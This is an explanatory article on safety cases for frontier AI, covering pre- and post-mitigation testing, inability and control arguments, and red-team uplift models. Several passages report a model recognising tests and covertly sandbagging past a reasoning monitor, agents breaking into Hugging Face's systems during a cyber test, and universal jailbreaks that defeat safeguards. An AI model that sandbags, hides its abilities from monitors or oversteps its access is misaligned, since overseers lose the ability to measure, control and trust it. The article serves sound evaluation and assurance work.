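# Safety cases for frontier AI: pre-mitigation arguments, post-mitigation arguments and through-life assurance

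## What a safety case is, and the two stages at which a model can be tested

A safety case is an organised set of reasons, backed by evidence, for believing that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The method developed in industries where a single failure can kill many people, such as nuclear power and offshore oil. AI developers and governments have since begun to apply it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases increasingly feature in leading developers' safety policies and in the International AI Safety Report. Typically, a developer writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. A reviewer then looks for weaknesses in the case, and a board or regulator makes the decision.

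### From design rules to arguments

Safety regulation in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to consist largely of design rules, which specified how firms should build their systems and required them to show that they had complied. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s turned opinion against this approach, because it did not push firms to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. In Britain, a government committee under Lord Robens argued in 1972 that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and let firms choose the methods.

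The offshore oil industry was late to adopt safety cases. On 6 July 1988, a disaster on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen led a public inquiry, and the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 put some of its main recommendations into law, according to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Under a safety case regime, a system is presumed unsafe until someone has made a convincing argument that it is safe.

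A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the safety of a system in "a given application" and "a given environment". This is the current wording in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's online safety guidance. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes its definition from the Ministry.

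Under this definition, a folder of test results is not a structured argument, because the reader would have to work out alone why the results show that the system is safe. The body of evidence can include test data, analysis, operating history and expert judgement. A compelling case is strong enough to convince a reviewer, people other than its authors can follow a comprehensible one, and a valid one has a conclusion that follows from its premises. These criteria are hard to apply, because the evidence almost never proves that a system is safe, and engineers have no agreed method for grading an argument that makes its conclusion likely without proving it.

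A "safe" system can still carry risk, but the Ministry wants every identified risk to be tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", a British regulatory phrase for the point at which the cost of reducing a risk further would be out of proportion to the benefit. The closing words about application and environment matter a great deal for AI. A language model behind a company's chat window, with filters running and staff watching for abuse, is in a different environment from the same model offered as a free download, and an argument that holds for the first may be worthless for the second.

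### What goes into one

Buhl and colleagues divide a frontier AI safety case into four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

Objectives define what "safe enough" means. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a ceiling on risk, where the probability that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths must stay below one in ten million per year. An objective can also be a comparison, such as a self-driving car being at least as safe as a human driver. Nobody could check the risk ceiling by waiting for such an event, since a system that met it would run for more than ten million years, on average, between events. A developer has to argue from things it can measure that the risk is below the ceiling.

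The arguments are a hierarchy of claims that together imply that the system meets its objectives. Evidence is the observable facts that support those claims, such as test results, forecasts, expert opinion and records of how the company runs itself. Scope is the range of conditions under which the case holds. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, anyone with a free account can use the model over the internet, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. The sketch also allows for one year of expected improvement in prompting and in scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in many steps. Once progress has used up that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

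A frontier model is also hardest to compare with an oil platform on scope, because a platform does one job in one place, while a general-purpose model can be given any request. Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario for such a model one by one.

Engineers usually lay out the argument as a tree. A small one, using the kinds of evidence in the same sketch, could look like this:

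- Top claim: released in this way, the model poses no unacceptable risk, because it is not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm.
  - First sub-claim: the developer has drawn its "red lines" for dangerous capabilities in the right places, so that a model below all of them could not cause such harm.
    - Evidence: a report on how the developer identified the risks, and the results of consulting experts on where the lines belong.
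  - Second sub-claim: the model is below every red line and will stay there for the period the case covers.
    - Evidence: the results of capability tests, a report from external red-teamers (people who try to make a system fail), and a forecast of what later improvements could add.

The top claim should follow if both sub-claims are true, but the argument fails if either is false, however strong the evidence for the other. For example, a developer could run flawless tests against a threshold set in the wrong place. The first sub-claim also distinguishes a safety case from a safety framework, the company-wide policy that lists a developer's capability thresholds and promises. A developer can show that it kept to its policy by showing that its model is below the thresholds, but a safety case must also show that keeping to the policy avoids unacceptable risk.

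*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adds an optional step of attaching a probability to each claim and combining the probabilities. If claims A and B must both hold, then P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B). Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in B, and 95% confident in A if B is true. Her confidence that both hold is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The remaining 10% is the chance that the argument has failed to establish its conclusion, not the chance of a catastrophe, because the model might still be harmless.

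Real trees are much larger than this one, so engineers draw them in a standard notation. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. A rectangle holds a claim, which GSN calls a goal. A parallelogram holds the strategy, the reasoning that connects a claim to its sub-claims, and a circle refers to an item of evidence. Assumptions go in ovals at the side. The main alternative, from the British firm Adelard, is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), named after its three main kinds of node.

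Both notations are meant to make an argument easier to follow and therefore easier to challenge. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), includes an example argument that a system is safe because its makers have eliminated all the hazards. An oval beside it states the assumption that they have found all the credible hazards. A reader might miss that assumption in a page of prose, and for a general-purpose model it would be the first thing to question. But SCSC warns that using GSN does not establish the truth of anything. AISI is unsure how much formal structure suits AI, since most of the crucial details will depend on scientific debate about experiments.

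### The model before and after its safeguards

Much of the evidence in such a tree comes from testing, and a developer has to decide which version of the model to test. The choice depends on mitigations, or safeguards, which are measures the developer adds to reduce harm, such as training the model to refuse some requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, checking user accounts or monitoring use.

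*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines a pre-mitigation model as one that has no safeguards and refuses no requests. It should be at least roughly as capable as the finished product on uncontroversial tasks, and ideally its performance reflects the model's full capabilities. A post-mitigation model has its safeguards in place and is the version people normally use, through a chat service.

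A model can behave very differently with and without safeguards while knowing the same things. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) removed the safeguards from models in Meta's Llama 3 family, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, although Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct complied far more often than the rest of the family. Without safeguards, compliance rose to as much as 95%, but scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge hardly changed. Those scores rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama 3 model to about 85% for the largest. Meta's safeguards had changed how the models responded to requests without removing their knowledge, so a high refusal rate is not evidence of low capability.

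Developers often have no ready-made pre-mitigation version of a model to test. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it, and its developer then trains it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. As Bowen and colleagues point out, the developer may teach it to refuse some requests in that same round of training. In that case, no version of the model was ever fully useful but not yet trained to refuse. The text predictor from the first stage is a poor substitute because it has not had the training that turns its knowledge into usable help. The developer therefore has to make a version for the tests that is trained to comply with all requests, called a "helpful-only" model.

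Developers therefore have to reconstruct the test model, and they have not always done so thoroughly. Meta reported cybersecurity tests of Llama 3 models "without guardrails", yet Bowen and colleagues note that these models still refused requests. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models but did not make clear how often that version refused. These refusals matter because a model that declines a task scores no better than one that cannot do it, and so looks less dangerous than it is. Making a helpful-only model also creates a security risk, because anyone who stole it would have a capable system without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues accept that developers would need strict security and tight limits on access.

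### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer could make into four kinds. They illustrate these kinds with a robber, who stands for the AI system, and a diamond he must not steal.

| Argument | What the developer claims | Why the diamond is safe | Version of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with all restrictions removed. | The robber is a baby. | Pre-mitigation |
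| Control | The model might cause one if left free, but the restrictions around it make that impossible. | The robber is behind bars. | Post-mitigation |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause serious harm, but it reliably behaves as its developer intends. | The robber does not steal. | Post-mitigation |
| Deference | AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the model to be safe. | The head of the security firm vouches for it. | Either |

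The first three entries in the last column follow Bowen and colleagues, who match inability with the pre-mitigation model, and control and trustworthiness with the post-mitigation one. The fit is a little rough, partly because Bowen and colleagues are concerned mainly with people misusing a model, whereas Clymer and colleagues also consider AI systems that act against their developers. On the post-mitigation side, refusal looks like trustworthiness when the developer has trained it into the model, and like control when a separate filter blocks the answer. Control arguments also depend on capability, because the developer has to show that neither the model nor its users can get round the restrictions. Bowen and colleagues leave out deference, which could apply at either stage because an adviser could vouch for a model with or without its safeguards.

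Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down the table as models become more powerful, because an inability argument no longer holds once a model gains the ability in question. The science behind the lower rows is much less settled. When AISI set out its research plans in 2024, it thought nobody could yet write a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than those of the time.

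In principle, though, one sound argument is enough to support the top claim. A model that is incapable of causing serious harm, for example, doesn't need safeguards to prevent it. Bowen and colleagues dispute a view based on this idea, which holds that safety tests exist to confirm a single compelling safety case and that the developer can stop testing once they have done so. Safety engineers expect to keep revising the argument from a system's first design until its retirement.

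## The pre-mitigation argument: showing that the model could not do the harm

Developers relied heavily on the pre-mitigation argument, also called the inability argument, while their models were weak enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, states that its most advanced models of April 2025 could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards. Less than a year and a half later, OpenAI released a model that it judged to have reached its highest threshold for cyberattacks.

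Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote out every step of an inability argument about cyberattacks. They chose this danger because researchers already understood fairly well how such attacks happen. They call the template a proof of concept and warn that some of its claims could be false.

### One branch, from the top claim to a test score

The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer releases it. A full safety case would need similar trees for biological weapons, loss of control and other dangers, and the developer would have to show that the combined risk is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues state the claim in words because they think nobody can yet reliably check whether a frontier model meets a numerical limit on risk.

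They then divide cyberattacks into conventional attacks, which resemble known ones, and novel attacks, which do not. A developer can list conventional attacks and test for them, but cannot test for attacks nobody has thought of. For novel attacks, the developer therefore undertakes to monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case if a new attack appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. This could fail if harm occurred before monitoring detected it, or if the developer was unwilling to withdraw a profitable product. Once the model's weights are public, taking it offline does not work because other people have copies. The inability argument therefore depends partly on what the developer does after release.

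For conventional attacks, the next step is to choose risk models, accounts of how the model could lead to a particular harm. Each one combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the example Goemans and colleagues work through in full, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. They advise developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least sophisticated abilities, because a model that cannot enable a simple attack probably cannot enable a hard one. This assumes that the developer has found the easiest routes to harm. Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with national cybersecurity authorities.

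The chosen risk model requires two abilities, finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them. Evaluators cannot test a model on a real power station, so they use proxy tasks that are practical to run and on which success should correlate with success in a real attack. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles that require finding a string of characters hidden in a target system. Scoring is easy because the model either finds the string or does not. The assumption is that a model that fails the puzzles would also be no help with the real attack. This could be false if the puzzles leave out something that matters in practice, or if several modest abilities together make the model more useful to an attacker than its separate scores suggest. Evaluators under commercial pressure might also pick tasks that the model does badly on.

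The pass mark comes from people. Evaluators measure how well a non-expert and a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level up, do on the same puzzles with only an internet search to help them. The developer then has to show that:

score of a non-expert with the model < score of an apprentice without it

If this holds, the model has not raised the non-expert to the next skill level. But the comparison depends on the accuracy of the human scores, and volunteers in a study may not try as hard as real attackers. It also measures only skill, so it would not detect a model that let attackers attack a hundred times as many targets without making them more skilled. Goemans and colleagues leave this problem for later research.

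Next, evaluators decide how to run the tests. They can have the model work through the puzzles as an agent, either alone or with occasional hints from an evaluator, or they can give it to human participants and measure how much it helps them. Human studies come closest to the risk model but are expensive. Automated tests cover an attacker who builds an agent from the model, which may achieve more than the attacker could by typing questions into a chat window. The assumption is that the chosen set-ups cover the ways attackers would really use the model.

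Finally, the evaluators run the tests and the model scores below the pass mark. To conclude that it lacks the ability, they must assume that they drew out everything it could do. The developer can then reason back up the tree: the model cannot do the proxy tasks, so it cannot enable the easiest attacks, so it is unlikely to enable harder ones, so the cyber risk is acceptable.

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false. If we instead give each claim a probability, as Clymer and colleagues do, we can see how quickly small doubts add up. This branch contains six assumptions below the top claim: that the developer can contain novel attacks, and that the risk models, proxy tasks, pass mark, test set-ups and elicitation are adequate. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each one, given that the others hold. Her confidence in all six is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, and this covers only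 one risk model.

### Why a low score can mislead

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability. Evaluators try better prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, build scaffolding around it and train it further on examples of the task. Goemans and colleagues recommend repeating this on a separate set of practice problems until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and extra effort brings little improvement. How much elicitation is needed depends on the attacker. Light elicitation may be enough for a risk model about novices, but a government could train the model on a private database of vulnerabilities that the evaluators could not reproduce.

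Evaluators can also miss a capability if they end a test too soon. In one test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's experts asked its model Astra to break into a widely used web browser, with up to 64 copies of the model working as assistants. Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some protections, so evaluators who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

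Refusals can also hide ability. Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about the practical know-how involved in making biological weapons, below OpenAI's pass mark of 80%, but it refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The true figure lies between the two, and it is safer to use the higher one in an inability argument.

OpenAI describes its test results as "a lower bound on potential capabilities", because more prompting, further training, longer runs or different scaffolding could bring out more. This is a serious problem for an inability argument, which needs an upper bound. If a model fails a test, that shows only that these evaluators, with these methods, did not get it to succeed. The developer therefore has to include a safety margin, by setting the highest acceptable score low enough that the model would still be harmless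 if someone later got more out of it. Goemans and colleagues recommend this. They also want developers to follow public leaderboards to see how much new tools and scaffolding improve similar models, although some people who find improvements will keep them secret.

Better elicitation cannot make up for a missing risk model. The 2024 template covers people who attack with a model's help, and Goemans and colleagues considered attacks by a model on its own still speculative. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a cybersecurity test. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had in effect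 relied on an inability argument without writing it down, so no reviewer could challenge it.

### Models that recognise tests or underperform on purpose

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues treated this as hypothetical and thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. To sandbag only when it matters, a model has to recognise that someone is testing it. Researchers can look for signs of this recognition in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

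Two measurements from 2026 show that Astra often recognises tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, placed Astra in six settings designed to elicit deceit or sabotage. In OpenAI's published results, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At Astra's highest effort, the figure was 50.6%. OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks in a simulated workspace. Astra showed such awareness 9.6% of the time, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 2.8% of the time. The rate was 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. These figures exclude any recognition that a model did not write down.

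This badly undermines tests of behaviour. Apollo concluded that, given so much awareness and so little time for testing, Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. Tests of ability are less affected. A capture-the-flag puzzle is obviously a test, but the inability argument breaks down only if the model notices this and then holds back.

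OpenAI therefore tested how well Astra could deliberately underperform, or sandbag, when told to. Instructions to underperform cut its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second AI system then checked Astra's reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When Astra was also told to avoid detection, this monitor caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. On a set of programming tasks, the monitor caught none of Astra's sandbagging. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra. Because Astra was following instructions, these tests are evidence that it can hide its abilities, but not that it is inclined to.

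A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *p* be the reviewer's probability, before the test, that the model has the dangerous ability. Let *h* be the chance that a model with the ability would fail the test anyway, through poor elicitation or on purpose. A model without the ability always fails. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model that failed nonetheless has the ability is

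*hp* / (*hp* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose *p* is 50%. A failed test lowers the probability to about 5% if *h* is 5%, but only to 23% if *h* is 30%. Nobody knows the value of *h* for a model like Astra, and monitors that miss most sandbagging cannot lower it much. Sandbagging does not weaken the evidence from a pass, since a model cannot fake an ability it lacks, although it may have seen the answers during training.

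Goemans and colleagues' main defence is to train the model on correct solutions to the task. They argue that a model could resist this training only after a sudden jump in ability, and that a developer could look for such jumps by comparing successive models. But the training can still fail to bring out an ability, for example if the solutions do not suit the way the model works. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the cruder alternative of assuming the highest level of ability that the evidence does not rule out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument about misaligned models with the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that those capabilities might be stronger than it believes, and that models might recognise tests more often than it believes.

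### Failing to rule an ability out

Testing may show that a model has a dangerous ability, show that it does not, or leave the question open. "We cannot rule it out" describes the last outcome. The inability argument then fails, even though the model has not been shown to be dangerous, because a safety case requires the developer to prove that the model lacks the ability. Anthropic and OpenAI have each been unable to rule out a dangerous ability in a leading model.

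Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Models that reach a threshold require stricter safeguards, which are grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic must also apply the stricter safeguards if it has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic science background obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

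According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below this threshold not to need the extra safeguards. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the proxy tasks, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside experts who tested it reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried. None of this showed that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic was still investigating when it released the model. Anthropic noted that models take longer to assess as they get closer to a threshold, so an inability argument takes longest to make when it matters most. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4, the next level up, and kept the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at the lower level because it had improved less.

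Anthropic responded by adding filters, which at first covered only biological weapons, and by tightening security against theft of the model's weights. It said it might remove these protections if Opus 4 later proved to be below the threshold. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that one of its strongest models, Claude Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon.

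OpenAI's doubts about Astra lasted less than four weeks. A model reaches Critical, OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level of ability. It cited internal tests from the previous few days and expert judgement, but gave no scores.

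By 1 September, OpenAI had more evidence and a firmer conclusion, that Astra met the Critical threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored perfectly on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of these flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. It also broke into a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

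The evidence was mixed. Irregular, a security firm that tested Astra for OpenAI, gave it 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A reviewer could reasonably doubt whether two or three successes amount to "many" critical systems. But those successes are enough to defeat an inability argument, because one convincing demonstration of an ability outweighs any number of failed attempts to elicit it.

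The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework called for the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI paused only some training runs and the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. It released Astra on 3 September. By then it was arguing that its safeguards would sufficiently reduce the risk, and no longer that the model could not do the harm.

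### What the argument still covers

By September 2026, the two companies could use inability arguments for only some of the most serious harms:

| Model | Harm | Company's finding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Helping novices to make known biological or chemical weapons | Treated as able, as a precaution |
| GPT-6 Astra | Helping experts to develop new biological threats, or making a biological weapon without human help | Below the threshold |
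| GPT-6 Astra | Attacking well-defended systems without human help | Able |
| GPT-6 Astra | Speeding up AI research as much as a skilled assistant for every researcher would | Below the threshold |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Helping people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Able |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons | Not able, "with some uncertainty" |
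| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Automating AI research | Well below human researchers |

The argument still covers new biological weapons and the automation of AI research, though not very securely. Both companies have since released stronger models, so it may now cover less.

OpenAI relies on four proxy tests for new biological threats, three of them introduced with Astra. In one, the model predicts how well variants of a virus shell will package. Astra scored 0.528, almost exactly the same as its predecessor, against a pass mark of 0.6. In another, the model predicts which of three bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of which mammals, and a helpful-only version scored 0.45 against a pass mark of 0.75. OpenAI admits that the pass marks for the new tests were hard to set, and it drew on a survey of 14 outside experts. The tests are also indirect measures of the harm, since predicting the result of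 an experiment is easier than designing a pathogen. OpenAI is retiring an older test of protein binding, on which Astra scored zero and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. That zero is hard to take as proof of inability, because SecureBio, an outside evaluator, found that Astra was the first model it had tested to design viable proteins within the limits of its task.

Anthropic did not rely fully on the model's inability either. It judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace rare experts, but it kept its existing biological safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1, the generally released version. MCNAIR independently reviewed the public evidence for that judgement and pointed out that Anthropic depended on tests that take a lot of human work. Such tests are difficult to repeat for every new model, and Anthropic released another model in November.

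OpenAI tested Astra's ability to do AI research on 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, which was below the company's threshold. This leaves little margin for an argument that has to allow for better scaffolding and longer runs. Thresholds can also change. Anthropic updated its thresholds for AI research and new weapons in August 2026, so "below the threshold" may not mean the same thing from one year to the next.

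The strongest models are now too capable for the pre-mitigation argument to hold for known biological weapons and serious cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model, and that Anthropic can offer Fable to everyone because Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Old proxy tasks have also become too easy. OpenAI has retired its internal capture-the-flag suite, the kind of test on which Goemans and colleagues built their template, because recent models do too well on it.

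A developer can make the argument for a smaller model by comparing it with a stronger one. Anthropic (2026) argued that Claude Sonnet 5 was below its threshold for automating AI research because it did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. This takes far less work than making a new argument, but it holds only if Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 was correct.

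## The post-mitigation argument: showing that the safeguards hold

A developer that cannot show that its model is incapable of serious harm has to argue that its safeguards will prevent that harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls this argument a control safety case. Arguments about containing an untrusted model belong here too, since they also depend on the restrictions around the model.

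The most detailed public example is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which describes an imaginary developer whose AI assistant would, without safeguards, give real help to someone planning a large-scale attack. The developer has to show that the safeguards keep the expected harm below a set limit. AISI, some of whose researchers worked on the paper, explains in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that the aim was to connect red-teaming results to decisions about release. Without such a connection, it is hard to tell whether a safeguard that took experts seven hours to defeat is strong enough.

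### The attacker, the safeguards and the red team

The attacker in this safety case is a novice who acts alone, has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The developer must first show that the assistant could raise risk above the limit only by helping such people along one known route. That premise does not fit the strongest models of 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists mid-tier nation states and cybercrime groups among the attackers its safeguards have to hold back, and Anthropic thought Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A developer of such a model would need to add branches to the argument to cover these attackers.

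The imaginary developer uses several layers of safeguards:

- It trains the assistant to refuse requests that could help with the attack.
- Classifiers, which are separate AI models, check each request and each answer and block the harmful ones.
- It suspends and then bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, and reports the worst cases to the authorities. Identity checks make it hard for a banned user to open a new account.
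- It pays people who report jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round the safeguards. It also buys jailbreaks on the black market if the price falls to what a novice might pay.
- Every 24 hours, it retrains the assistant and the classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks.

To find out how much effort an attacker needs to get past these layers, experts on the danger write a set of harmful requests covering each stage of an attack. They hide the requests from the staff who build the safeguards, who might otherwise tune the safeguards to the test. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers from the protected model. Each answer receives a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the unprotected model's answer. The developer plots the number of requests each red-teamer has had fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards.

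Account bans need separate treatment, because a red-teamer who keeps losing accounts has less time to look for jailbreaks. The developer lets red-teamers continue after an offence that would normally get them banned, but adds the time they would have needed to get a new account to the time they spent. A second red team estimates this extra time by trying to get past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the estimate to account for illegal methods that the team cannot try.

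The results are useful only if the red-teamers try hard. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the developer to hire skilled contractors with no shares in the company, pay them bonuses for success and drop those who do much worse than the rest. Red-teamers may also start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker needs answers to particular questions in a particular order. These choices are meant to make the safeguards look weaker than they would be against a typical novice, so that the safety case is conservative.

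### From hours of effort to expected harm

The next step is what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. Uplift is the extra harm that the assistant makes possible, compared with a world in which the developer had not released it. The model has these inputs:

- *a*, the number of attempts per year, and *D*, the average damage from a successful one
- *f*(*t*), the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to spend
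- *p*<sub>none</sub>(*t*), the chance that an attacker succeeds after time *t* without the assistant
- *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*t*), the same chance with the unprotected assistant
- *Q*, the number of harmful requests per unit of time that a novice would make to the unprotected assistant
- *E*(*r*), the time it takes to get *r* requests past the safeguards

Only *E*(*r*) comes from the red team. The others are expert estimates, and the experts use the results of capability tests for *p*<sub>pre</sub> and *Q*. In each scenario, the expected harm per year is

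*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

and the uplift is

*U* = *R*<sub>post</sub> − *R*<sub>none</sub>

(The paper prints *p*<sub>pre</sub> in its formula for *R*<sub>none</sub>, but its definitions call for *p*<sub>none</sub>.) The chance of success against the protected assistant, *p*<sub>post</sub>, follows from

*p*<sub>post</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

An attacker needs time *r*/*Q* to work through *r* requests with the unprotected assistant. With the safeguards in place, the attacker needs additional time *E*(*r*) and then has the same chance of success. The safeguards in this model therefore only slow attackers down, and they reduce harm because many attackers give up before they get far enough.

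As an example with invented numbers, suppose that five novices a year attempt an attack, that a successful attack does $1 billion of damage, and that a novice would make ten requests a week to the unprotected assistant. The red team finds that getting past the safeguards adds 0.3 weeks to each request, or a day and a half of a five-day week. Ten requests now take four weeks instead of one, so attackers progress at a quarter of the speed. After 12 weeks with the protected assistant, an attacker has made as much progress as they would have in 3 weeks with the unprotected one.

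| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Chance of success without the assistant | With the unprotected assistant | With the protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 60% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 30% | 0.1% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 40 weeks | 10% | 1% | 12% | 2% |
| Weighted average | | 0.13% | 2.4% | 0.29% |
| Expected harm per year | | $6.5 million | $120 million | $14.5 million |

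The unprotected assistant would add $113.5 million of expected harm a year, and the protected one adds $8 million. If the developer's limit is $10 million, it can release the assistant.

The result depends heavily on the red team's estimate of how long attackers need per request. If they really need only half a day, they would progress at half speed. If the chances of success after 2, 6 and 20 weeks with the unprotected assistant are 0.1%, 1% and 5%, the uplift is then $36.5 million, well over the limit.

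A universal jailbreak, which works on many different harmful requests, would be even worse because an attacker would not need extra time to evade the safeguards for each new request. If it took a week to find, an attacker with 12 weeks would have 11 weeks of full help from the model, and most of the $113.5 million would return. The imaginary developer relies on bans and daily retraining to stop a jailbreak from working for that long.

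Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They list six assumptions and admit that some are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes. An assistant that inspired more people to try, or made successful attacks more destructive, would violate this assumption, because the model uses the same *a* and *D* with and without the assistant.

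Another assumption is that attackers keep making the same requests however long it takes to evade the safeguards. They could instead give up on the assistant and use other sources. If *E*(*r*) is large enough, the formula gives a negative uplift, which would mean that releasing the assistant made the world safer by wasting attackers' time. A cautious developer would never let *p*<sub>post</sub> fall below *p*<sub>none</sub>.

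To compare the uplift with a limit, the developer has to convert the risk levels in its safety policy, usually descriptions such as "high", into a number of deaths or dollars per year. The uplift model doesn't determine how much expected harm is acceptable, so somebody has to decide that. The imaginary developer releases the assistant only if the estimate is below the limit. It must also show that risk would stay below the limit for another month if the safeguards suddenly failed, so that it would have time to respond. It keeps updating the estimate after release.

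This approach suits attacks that take novices weeks and require many requests. If an attacker could do great harm with a few answers in a few days, delaying them would offer little protection, and a month would be far too long to respond. Clymer and colleagues leave such dangers as an open problem.

### What testers found in 2025 and 2026

Developers have published a good deal of red-team evidence. The longest series of outside tests comes from AISI, which reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the answers AISI obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

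The safeguards had nonetheless become much harder to break in some areas. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. Its experts got past the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known flaw. The second system took them more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak, and AISI expected that a novice would need far longer. Progress was uneven, though. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that jailbreaks took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Xander Davies leads AISI's red team and co-wrote the example safety case.

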